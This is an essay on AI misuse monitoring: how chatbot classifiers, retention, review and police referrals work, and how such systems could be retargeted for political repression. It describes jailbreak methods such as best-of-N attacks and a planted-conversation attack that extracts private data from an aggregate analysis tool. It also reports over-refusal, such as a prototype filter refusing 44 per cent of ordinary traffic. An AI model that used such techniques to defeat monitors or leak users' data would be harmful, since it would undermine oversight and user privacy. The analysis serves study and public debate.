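# AI misuse monitoring and the risk of political repression

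## What misuse monitoring is and why it raises the question of repression

Misuse monitoring is the review, by software and staff, of what people ask an AI model and what it answers, to find uses that the provider forbids. Its strongest justification is the risk of catastrophic misuse, in which somebody uses a model to help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attacks. The companies behind the big chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), also look for much less serious misuse, and they now refer some of what they find to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in that quarter but gave no baseline for judging the number. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, recounts that Anthropic reported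 a Claude chat in which a woman had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and that deputies arrested her at home.

A government could use many of the same monitoring tools to find its critics. Whether it could use all of them depends on what a provider does with a dangerous request, and on how much of that is needed to prevent catastrophes.

### What a provider can see and do

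ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. Those computers receive every prompt as readable text and generate every answer. End-to-end encryption keeps the operator of a messaging app like Signal from reading its users' messages, but an ordinary chatbot has no equivalent because the model needs readable text to work on. People can keep their conversations from the provider only by downloading a model and running it on their own machine.

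A provider that finds a dangerous request can refuse it, record it, restrict the account or report the person. These responses affect the user very differently, though people often group them together as "safety measures".

Refusal happens within the conversation, when the model declines a request or answers it without the dangerous part. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company wants ChatGPT to discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons while omitting detailed operational instructions. A model can refuse without knowing who is asking or keeping a record of the request. If a stranger at a library terminal asks for a nerve agent recipe, for example, the model can withhold it without identifying them.

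Recording ties an exchange to a person. A classifier, a program that scores whether a text belongs to a category (here, forbidden content), flags the exchange for blocking or human review. The provider decides how long to keep it. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a consumer deletes leaves the company's storage within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, though, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The scores can therefore outlast the text by five years, and they could count against someone after the conversation needed to check their fairness is gone.

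Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including those of some business customers for whom it previously retained nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a classifier that checks single messages may miss the attack. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled path, for instance after it has been flagged, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

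Restriction means warnings, limits on sharing, or the loss of the account. Users can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. To be effective, a ban must also cover the person's other accounts and prevent new ones, as OpenAI tries to do. This requires the provider to recognise the same person across accounts, though it doesn't need to know their legal name.

Reporting is the only one of the four that brings in the state. OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", after trained staff have read the exchange in context and a smaller team has investigated further. The criteria are deliberately flexible, and a user need not have mentioned a target, a means or a time. Governments can also request user data, which OpenAI (2025) promises to disclose only in response to valid legal process, or where it believes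 in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests, which are small numbers for a service of that size.

### Catastrophic misuse and ordinary wrongdoing

A threat to shoot people in a sheriff's office is serious, but it differs from catastrophic misuse in more than the number of people who could die. Police can investigate a shooting afterwards, a court can punish it, and the prospect of punishment deters at least some people. A trial cannot repair the damage done by a pandemic. The case for stopping people in advance, on thin evidence, is therefore much stronger for an engineered pathogen than for robbery or fraud. There is hardly any case for doing so with offensive speech, which is lawful in many countries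 and which people can answer or ignore.

The companies' rules do not follow this line. OpenAI prohibits weapons development and terrorism, but the same list also includes threats, intimidation, harassment, "illicit activity" and attempts to get around its safeguards. The test for a referral is imminent harm to others, at any scale. By far the largest category of reports in OpenAI's published figures is child sexual exploitation, with 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the US clearinghouse for such cases. Few people would object to those reports, but they show that the system mostly handles ordinary crime, however grave, so the threat of bioweapons cannot justify all of it.

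### The vulnerable world argument

The most developed version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back because inventions cannot be undone. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

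His main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organisations can make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have found the method, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal.

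What makes such a discovery fatal is the condition of the world that receives it. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake.
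- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade. This threshold is far above what most people would call a catastrophe and most of what an AI provider tries to prevent.

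Bostrom arrives at policing by ruling out the alternatives. Trying to stop technological development altogether is hopeless. Keeping a discovery secret works only until somebody repeats it, controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere, and deterrence doesn't work on people who don't mind dying. That leaves "extremely effective preventive policing" of individuals, and strong global governance to counter the destructive incentives of states. For the policing, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and suspicious footage goes to an officer who can question the wearer or send a police unit. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

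A chatbot provider follows the familiar sequence of automated classification, human review and possibly a report to the police, but applies it to a much smaller part of life, what people type. Misuse monitoring also resembles the more modest measures that Bostrom suggests for the meantime, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service so that not everybody can buy a machine, because an AI provider also controls access to a dangerous capability. But unlike a DNA company, which sees only orders for DNA, an AI provider has to look through tax questions, marital troubles and drafts of political leaflets to find a request about a virus.

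### What Bostrom concedes, and what his critics add

Bostrom acknowledges that better tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that people who believe they are permanently on the record might become guarded and bland. A surveillance system takes years to build, and a black ball might give only days of warning, so the system would have to be ready beforehand. That would mean building what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" and hoping that nobody uses it for repression. He proposes dividing control so that several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each sees only the information it legitimately needs. He leaves open whether such safeguards would hold in practice, but adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic.

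One common objection is that hardly anybody wants mass destruction. Terrorists usually want something else, which leaves room for bargaining, and the groups that want destruction for its own sake are small and often incompetent. This is true, but Bostrom argues that even a small number of such people could be dangerous. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take for a given black ball to devastate civilisation; it might be one, a hundred or thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, the risk grows with the logarithm of the number of such people, so halving 8,000 lowers it by log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. (Bostrom's own estimate for a halving is 5 to 10 per cent.) The rarity of such people is therefore reassuring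 only if the technology is hard to use, which is disputed.

A different objection is that surveillance power is itself a catastrophic risk. Some of the largest death tolls of the twentieth century came from governments that killed or starved their own populations, and a state that could watch everybody would be very hard to remove. Nor does having the power to prevent a disaster give a government any particular reason to use it that way. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism also produces a significant share of the people who want mass destruction. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion. If he is right, oppressive surveillance would enlarge the group it was built to catch. A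 novel is weak evidence for that, and Ćirković offers no measurement. The logarithm also weakens his case, because on the same assumptions doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. The worry about what governments do with such power does not depend on his effect.

Bostrom can reply to most of this that he never recommended the Panopticon. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Critics who point to vaccines or protective equipment as better answers to a pathogen are, strictly speaking, discussing a different case, since a technology that cheap defences can neutralise is not a black ball. The reply is fair, but it limits how the paper can be used. By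 Bostrom's own account, the paper contains almost nothing on the downsides of surveillance, so nobody can cite it as having weighed them. It also supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, which almost by definition excludes protest.

### Four components of a repressive system

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet serious abuses seem to be extremely rare. He wonders whether somebody could design a surveillance system that suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves people at least as free as they are now. He doesn't offer a design, but he finds it encouraging that most existing systems developed with little outside oversight, which leaves obvious improvements to try.

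Part of the answer to the puzzle is surely that Apple cannot imprison anyone, and knowledge alone does not repress people. A monitoring system becomes an instrument of repression when it has four features: it reads everyone's messages, it keeps records that identify the writers, it selects targets by a rule that somebody can change, and it has a channel to the police or some other force. Removing any one of these makes the system much less useful to a repressive government, though not always useless. For example, a provider that reads every message but keeps no records could still censor by refusing to help with a leaflet, but it could not lead anyone to the leaflet's author.

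A fairly concrete test of misuse monitoring is then which of the four it needs to prevent catastrophic misuse, and which a provider can leave out. Reading, at least by machine, looks hard to avoid. The changeable rule is needed because attackers adapt and the classifiers have to adapt with them, but whoever can update a classifier to catch a new pathogen can probably also point it at something else. Anthropic has a real argument for keeping text long enough to see a pattern, but an argument for keeping text for 30 days does not justify keeping scores for seven years. The channel to the police is the most contestable. After one model refuses, a would-be attacker can still try another, which is a reason to report somebody who is plainly building a weapon, but not much of a reason to report anyone else.

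Most of the evidence that bears on these choices predates chatbots. Research on preventive detention, the practice of holding people for what they are predicted to do, can show how often experts wrongly call somebody dangerous. This is relevant to Bostrom, who expects that after a few cities have been destroyed the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But the error rates in those studies can't be applied to a classifier, because the people studied mostly had a known history of violence and chatbot users mostly have none. Research on precautionary policing, where police act on a possible grave harm before there is evidence that it is likely, documents what happened to powers that legislatures granted against terrorism. Those powers belonged to the state and were subject to statutes and courts, so a private company with its own terms of service may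 widen its targets faster or more slowly. Studies of self-censorship can detect whether people avoid lawful subjects once they learn they are being watched. These studies mostly concern search engines, websites and social media, and people may well tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

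## How providers detect catastrophic requests, and how easily the target can be changed

The best documented system for catching catastrophic requests is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which its researchers described in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026. Their work is good evidence that a provider can block requests about a very narrow subject without knowing who sent them. It also suggests that the provider could switch the filter to a different subject within weeks.

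### From a written list to a filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a document in ordinary English, which they call a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted categories of conversation. Their printed example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any "Schedule 1" chemical, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, and help with evading the checks that suppliers run on buyers. The permitted categories include school chemistry, the chemistry of fireworks, grant proposals and making a sandwich. They also include building a bomb and planning an assassination, because the researchers wanted this classifier to react only to chemical weapons and had to teach it to ignore other dangers.

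A language model then writes questions for each category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers, and software creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples. The first scores what the user types, and the second scores the answer while the model is still producing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops once that estimate passes a threshold. Training the classifiers doesn't require customers' conversations. The ordinary, harmless examples that the researchers added came from contractors.

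The headline results come from two systems that are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 seriously tried, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of trying. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for any company to sell it.

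The second system covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It stopped over 95 per cent of attacks that were not in its training data, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. Those attacks were automated, though, and may well be less inventive than those of 183 people seeking a bounty.

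Some information gets through in either case. Sharma and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because making a weapon takes many steps and all of them have to work. In their illustrative model, a novice with an unprotected AI has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step. With the classifiers in place, the novice gets full detail on 60 per cent of steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success falls to 50 per cent. The average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, 0.95⁵⁰ is about 8 per cent, while 0.77⁵⁰ is about two in a million. Real steps aren't independent, and a novice who fails can ask again, so the exact figure means little. I think the argument supports only the general point that a filter can make a long technical project much less likely to succeed even if it lets some information through.

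### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the separate check on the user's text with a classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. This made the system harder to evade but increased the safeguards' compute use by half. To reduce it, they added a first classifier that needs less compute, which screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. It passed on about a tenth of traffic in an intermediate design and about 5.5 per cent in the final version.

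The first stage of the final version is a "linear probe", and it doesn't read text at all. When a language model works out its next token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has processed so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, w the weights and b a constant. A high z means the exchange resembles the forbidden examples. In training, z is averaged over 16 tokens at a time so that one alarming word can't get a whole conversation flagged. If the running score crosses a threshold, a version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times Haiku's.

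The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In the paper's worked example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The full system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads the question and answer together.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

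Most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, an apparent sevenfold gain in precision, probably isn't due to the new design. In the paper's own test, a system of the older type refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The saving in computing costs is much more impressive and matters more for the question of repression. Reading every message used to be expensive enough to make a provider hesitate, but with probes, adding another forbidden subject would take almost no extra computing power.

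This design also lets a provider block requests without knowing the user's name or storing a record. The classifiers compute a score from only the text of an exchange or the activations it produces, and the provider could discard everything once the answer ends. Anthropic's argument for keeping text is about a different kind of monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests.

A classifier with a narrow target can still flag innocent people. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set, but 26 per cent in a much harder set written for specialists. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces many such errors to probes that rely on a few telltale words, which experts routinely use for legitimate reasons. It proposes training the probe to look for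 several stretches of text that all suggest harmful intent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this method caught about 36 per cent more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes did. The people wrongly flagged by a narrow filter are therefore mainly chemists and biologists, and because real weapon-builders are so rare, almost everyone flagged can be harmless even when the flag rate is only 0.05 per cent.

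### Changing the list

Sharma and colleagues present the written list as an advantage because the provider can adapt the classifier to a new threat by editing the categories and generating new examples. A safety system needs this flexibility, but the provider could use the same procedure to add a category that has nothing to do with threats to life.

Anthropic has since changed the target of a working system. It launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a classifier that diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent. This change narrowed the filter, but the same steps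 would also work to broaden it.

Providers can also block more requests by changing the threshold. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It publishes a fairly detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block, from ransomware to attacks on power systems, and says the list may change. Anthropic's classifiers have already expanded beyond mass-casualty weapons and hacking. An Anthropic help page mentions classifiers for "distillation", which means training another model on Claude's answers, and for the development of frontier language models.

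A government has also influenced what the filter blocks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the United States imposed export controls on the model on June 12, 2026, that required the company to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, The Decoder reports, Anthropic had trained a new filter to deal with the jailbreak behind the dispute, though this meant rejecting more harmless programming tasks. The concern was hacking, and there is no sign that politics played a role. Still, the episode shows that a state can get a provider to tighten its filter in under three weeks without running the filter itself.

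### A worked example

To stop people from using a chatbot to organise protests, the owner of such a system, or a ministry with power over the owner, would replace the chemical-weapons page with one that forbids planning an unlicensed march, drafting a strike leaflet or advising people what to do if the police arrest them. The new page might still permit school essays on the history of protest, but it might forbid letters to the editor and persuasive essays, which the chemical-weapons page expressly permits.

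A team could reuse most of the system for a different target. A language model could write the training examples without any messages from real organisers. The team could keep the translation and paraphrase tools, the training code, the low-compute first stage and the mechanism that cuts off an answer, because none of these depends on the subject. It would still have to retrain the classifiers and choose new thresholds, but Anthropic's work on biology suggests that this takes weeks rather than years.

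A monitoring system redirected at unrest would not easily stay as accurate. The chemical-weapons list is based on a treaty annex that names the substances, but no comparable annex defines "unrest". Someone who asks which streets near the town hall will be closed on Saturday could be a marcher, a shopkeeper or a bus driver. The engineers would also need new test data. Sharma and colleagues grade an answer about weapons by counting how many of the necessary technical details it contains, and no such marking scheme exists for a political leaflet.

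There is some evidence that vague categories work less well. He et al. found that probes designed to judge a conversation as it unfolds lost much of their advantage on a general collection of "high-stakes" conversations, and attributed this partly to broad, loosely specified constitutions that no expert had checked. The result is only suggestive, because those conversations were also about ten times shorter than the ones about weapons and didn't test political speech.

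People can't count on a political filter being too inaccurate to use. Anthropic keeps false alarms low because customers who meet too many refusals will leave, but a government that wants to prevent protests may not mind if the filter also blocks ordinary users. Its targets can also be specific. The name of a banned party, or the date and place of a march, is easier to recognise than a disguised question about chemistry, so a classifier for such things might be more accurate than the original.

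Blocking would lose much of its power if the list targeted protest instead of weapons. Building a weapon takes dozens of difficult steps, so a filter that blocks help with some of them can stop the whole project. Writing a leaflet is a single step that people have always managed without a chatbot. To stop many protests, a government would also need records and a channel to the police, which blocking alone doesn't require.

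### Apple's plan to scan photographs

Critics made the argument about retargeting against Apple before chatbots were common. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30. A human reviewer would then check them, and Apple would report confirmed cases to the US clearinghouse.

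Two months later, fourteen computer scientists and security experts, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, replied in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that a scanner on the phone looks for whatever is in its database, whether or not it relates to child abuse, and that a government could demand that the operator add other material. Users could not tell, because the fingerprints don't reveal the pictures behind them. The experts also objected that scanning on the device reaches things a person has not chosen to share with anybody.

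Apple answered that it would refuse any such demand, as it had refused earlier government demands to weaken its users' privacy. It also said that every fingerprint had to come from at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions, that every iPhone worldwide would carry the same database, and that a human reviewer would see that a picture of a protest was not abuse. These safeguards would have made it hard to add a political image secretly, but they offered less protection against a government that openly changed the law and told Apple to comply or leave the market.

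Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, defended that decision in a letter to a campaign group that wanted Apple to revive the plan. He wrote that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance, which was largely the argument Apple's critics had made.

A chatbot provider's computers already receive the user's text, so a classifier doesn't open up a private space as Apple's scanner would have. In other respects the chatbot case is worse. Apple's system could recognise only pictures already in the database, or close copies of them, whereas a classifier can recognise a request that nobody has made before. Apple would also have had to send a new database to a billion phones, where researchers could at least notice the change. A provider can replace a classifier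 on its own servers overnight, and users can't check which list it came from unless the provider adopts something like confidential computing, which lets outsiders verify what software a server is running.

### Clio and the view from above

Classifiers detect things someone has already thought to forbid. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find problems that nobody has anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares it with Google Trends. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see cluster titles such as "debug web applications" and how common each cluster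 is, without reading anyone's chat. A run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the raw chats contained private information, compared with about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the descriptions that analysts see. For research on how people use AI, this method protects privacy better than having staff read chats.

Tamkin and colleagues state that for safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. This makes sense, since a provider can't ban a spammer it can't identify. But it means the operator can turn off the aggregate view's privacy protections when it has a reason to.

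Anthropic had such a reason during the 2024 US elections, when it worried about disinformation and other abuse. It had a model pick out conversations related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, "even if only loosely". This took a single yes-or-no question, and Anthropic did not have to train a new classifier. Clio clustered the results, and staff examined suspicious clusters, read some conversations and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. As a private company, Anthropic may prohibit this, and its rules did, but such campaigning is lawful and rather desirable in a democracy.

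Clio is also better suited to political monitoring than to preventing catastrophes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds patterns across many conversations and will miss a single case of extreme misuse. Several thousand people asking about the same demonstration would form a cluster, but one person working on a pathogen probably would not. Tamkin and colleagues also recognise the danger to civil liberties and list their precautions: strict limits on access, no analysis by geography and no automatic penalties based on clusters alone. Anthropic chose all of these precautions and could reverse them.

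Even the aggregate view may reveal more than its designers intended. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat Clio's layers of protection by planting specially written conversations among those it analyses. They used a local copy of Clio and fictional medical chats. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target chats, and when they named a disease they were almost always right. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Checks by another model missed major leaks.

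Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the risk, and described further filtering and limits on access. In August 2026 it opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers. It reported that independent testers had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who both plants conversations and sees the published results, which wider access makes more likely. Their experiment shows that several imperfect protections can fail together, though not that anyone has lost their privacy this way, and Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy if they do fail. A state with legal power over the provider wouldn't need the attack, because it could ask the provider to run the system with the protections off.

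### How long flagged conversations last

Retention periods differ between providers, and the published rules don't always treat flagged conversations separately. Anthropic's rules are the most explicit, with separate limits for the text and the scores of a flagged chat. As of 2025, OpenAI's policy was to erase a deleted chat within 30 days unless it had to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Google at that time kept Gemini chats that human reviewers had examined for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. It separated these chats from the user's account, which makes them much less useful to anyone looking for a particular person.

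For its most capable models, Anthropic normally keeps text for 30 days, or longer if a classifier has flagged it or the law requires it. Anthropic lets some eligible organisations use Fable without any retention, and others can hold their own encryption keys. Large customers can therefore negotiate some protection that isn't available to people with ordinary subscriptions.

Storage also lets a provider apply a new list to old conversations, whereas a filter that keeps nothing can check only what people type after the change. If Anthropic, or somebody with power over it, rewrote a list tomorrow, the company could run the new version on the last 30 days of prompts to its strongest models, the chats it had kept because of earlier flags, and whatever else users had left in their histories.

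## Why predictions of rare harm mostly catch harmless people

A classifier judges a text, whose author may be a toxicologist, a novelist, a bored teenager or a would-be mass murderer. Even if the classifier is very accurate, the texts it flags will rarely come from would-be mass murderers, because there are so few of them.

### One dangerous exchange in ten million

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged exchange is truly dangerous:

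P(dangerous | flagged) = P(flagged | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(flagged)

P(flagged | dangerous) is the share of dangerous exchanges that the classifier flags. P(dangerous) is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are dangerous. P(flagged) is the share of all exchanges that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly.

Only the last of these has a published value. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. The other inputs are assumptions. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges, ten of them come from people working towards a catastrophe, and the classifier catches all ten. At the published rate, it flags 50,000 exchanges in total, so one flag in 5,000 is right.

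Human reviewers then read all 50,000. Suppose they do very good work, dismissing 99 per cent of the 49,990 false alarms and keeping nine of the ten real cases. Their final list still contains about 500 false alarms alongside the nine real cases, so roughly 98 per cent of the cases on it are harmless.

The result depends heavily on how many dangerous exchanges there were to begin with:

| Catastrophic exchanges per 100 million (assumed) | Share of flags that are right | Share of cases that are right after review |
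|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 65% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A tenfold rise in the base rate makes a flag ten times as likely to be right. Cutting the flag rate to a tenth has the same effect if the classifier still catches the real cases, though a stricter threshold makes that less likely.

The same calculation in odds shows how much evidence it takes to be reasonably sure about somebody. If ten in 100 million exchanges are dangerous, the odds that any one of them is dangerous start at about 1 to 10 million. The flag multiplies those odds by 2,000, because it catches every dangerous exchange and only one in 2,000 of the others. The review multiplies them by 90, because it keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false ones. Together they multiply the odds by 180,000, which raises them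 to about 1 to 55, still well short of even.

Further review of the same conversation may not close that gap. The multiplication works only if each step adds independent evidence, and the words that misled a classifier can easily mislead a reviewer too. The missing factor would more likely come from outside that conversation, such as an order for a controlled chemical or a long series of conversations that make sense only as parts of one project.

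Breaking a provider's rules is also different from being dangerous. Providers usually count a flag as correct if the text belongs to a forbidden category. A student who tries to trick a chatbot into describing a nerve agent, just to see if it can be done, therefore counts as a correct detection, even though he is a false alarm for the police. So a provider could truthfully report that 90 per cent of its flags were correct even if almost none of the people flagged would have hurt anyone.

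### What a wrong flag costs

How much these errors matter depends on what the provider does next. If each of the 49,990 false alarms leads to a refusal that wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, the total is about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, spread over 100 million exchanges. That is a small loss if it stops ten attempts at a catastrophe, and still a fairly small one if it stops only one.

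If the police made a visit in all 509 cases left after review, about 500 of the visits would be to people who had planned nothing, many of them chemists and biologists. A visit may involve only a few questions at the door, but it can also lead to a search, the loss of a phone and laptop for months, or an arrest.

Many people would accept 500 wasted visits to find nine would-be mass killers. That is about 56 innocent people visited for each plotter, well below Bostrom's figure of a hundred in jail. If the nine exist, it is hard to argue against the visits, but the police would not know that they exist. In the top row of the table, the same 500 visits yield at most one plotter. After a year of fruitless visits, nobody could tell whether there had been no plotters, whether the classifier had missed them, or whether an officer had met one and believed his story.

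Referrals for more common crimes, such as ordinary violence, should be right more often, because far more people threaten to shoot somebody than try to make a pathogen. How much more often depends partly on how well anyone can predict violence, which researchers have studied since the 1960s.

### The patients New York had to move

Errors in preventive detention are hard to see. If a state locks up someone who would have harmed nobody, the prediction still looks correct because no harm occurs. The state can only find out how many such people it holds by releasing detainees and seeing what they do, which officials are reluctant to try.

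A 1966 US Supreme Court ruling created something close to that experiment in New York. Johnnie Baxstrom had finished a prison sentence in 1961, but the state kept him in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners, under a procedure with weaker safeguards than other psychiatric patients received. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* the Court held that this violated his right to equal protection. New York then had to transfer 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. Two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous, and they had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals.

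Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years. Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that 20 per cent assaulted somebody, counting attacks that caused no injury, so the psychiatrists had been wrong about four patients for every one they were right about. The state sent only 24 of the 967 back to a secure hospital.

This natural experiment is better evidence that the state had held people far too long than that it had been wrong to detain them in the first place. By 1966 most of them were middle-aged and had lived in institutions for years, and some may well have been dangerous at 25. Many also stayed in hospital after the transfer, and staff there could step in before a quarrel became an assault.

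The researchers also looked at 98 of the patients who eventually left hospital, 14 of whom became violent. Being under 50 and having a serious criminal record were the two facts that best separated the violent patients from the rest. Of the 36 patients with both, 11 became violent, compared with three of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but it would also have locked up 25 people who did not become violent. The way to make the fewest mistakes would have been to predict that nobody would be violent. That prediction is wrong 14 times out of 98, while the rule based on age and record is wrong 28 times.

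A second study suggested that the psychiatrists' errors came from more than excessive caution. Courts in New York had asked psychiatrists to say whether defendants who were unfit to stand trial were dangerous. Steadman and Cocozza followed those judged dangerous and those judged not dangerous for three years. Of the people who returned to the community, police later arrested 14 per cent of the "dangerous" group for a violent crime (13 of 96) and 16 per cent of the "not dangerous" group (11 of 70). None of the differences the researchers measured was statistically significant. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect, but that would not have been enough for courts that were detaining people on such predictions.

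Some research from the same period was more encouraging. Harry Kozol and his colleagues at a Massachusetts centre for dangerous offenders found that 8 per cent of the patients they recommended for release committed another violent offence, compared with 35 per cent of those a court released against their advice. Steadman objects that some of the second group had been free for much longer and so had more time to reoffend. Even if the figures are right, the team was wrong about nearly two of the people it advised against releasing for every one it was right about.

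A later American study gives the best evidence that clinicians can pick out the more dangerous patients. Zeiss, Fenn and colleagues compared patients whom doctors had committed for an extended period as dangerous with 31 similar patients held only briefly. Over one to five years, 61 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second physically assaulted somebody. But the difference appeared only after the first year, and the doctors' accuracy varied with the patient's ethnic group, which is a bad sign for any system that a government might use against a minority.

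### How far the tools have improved

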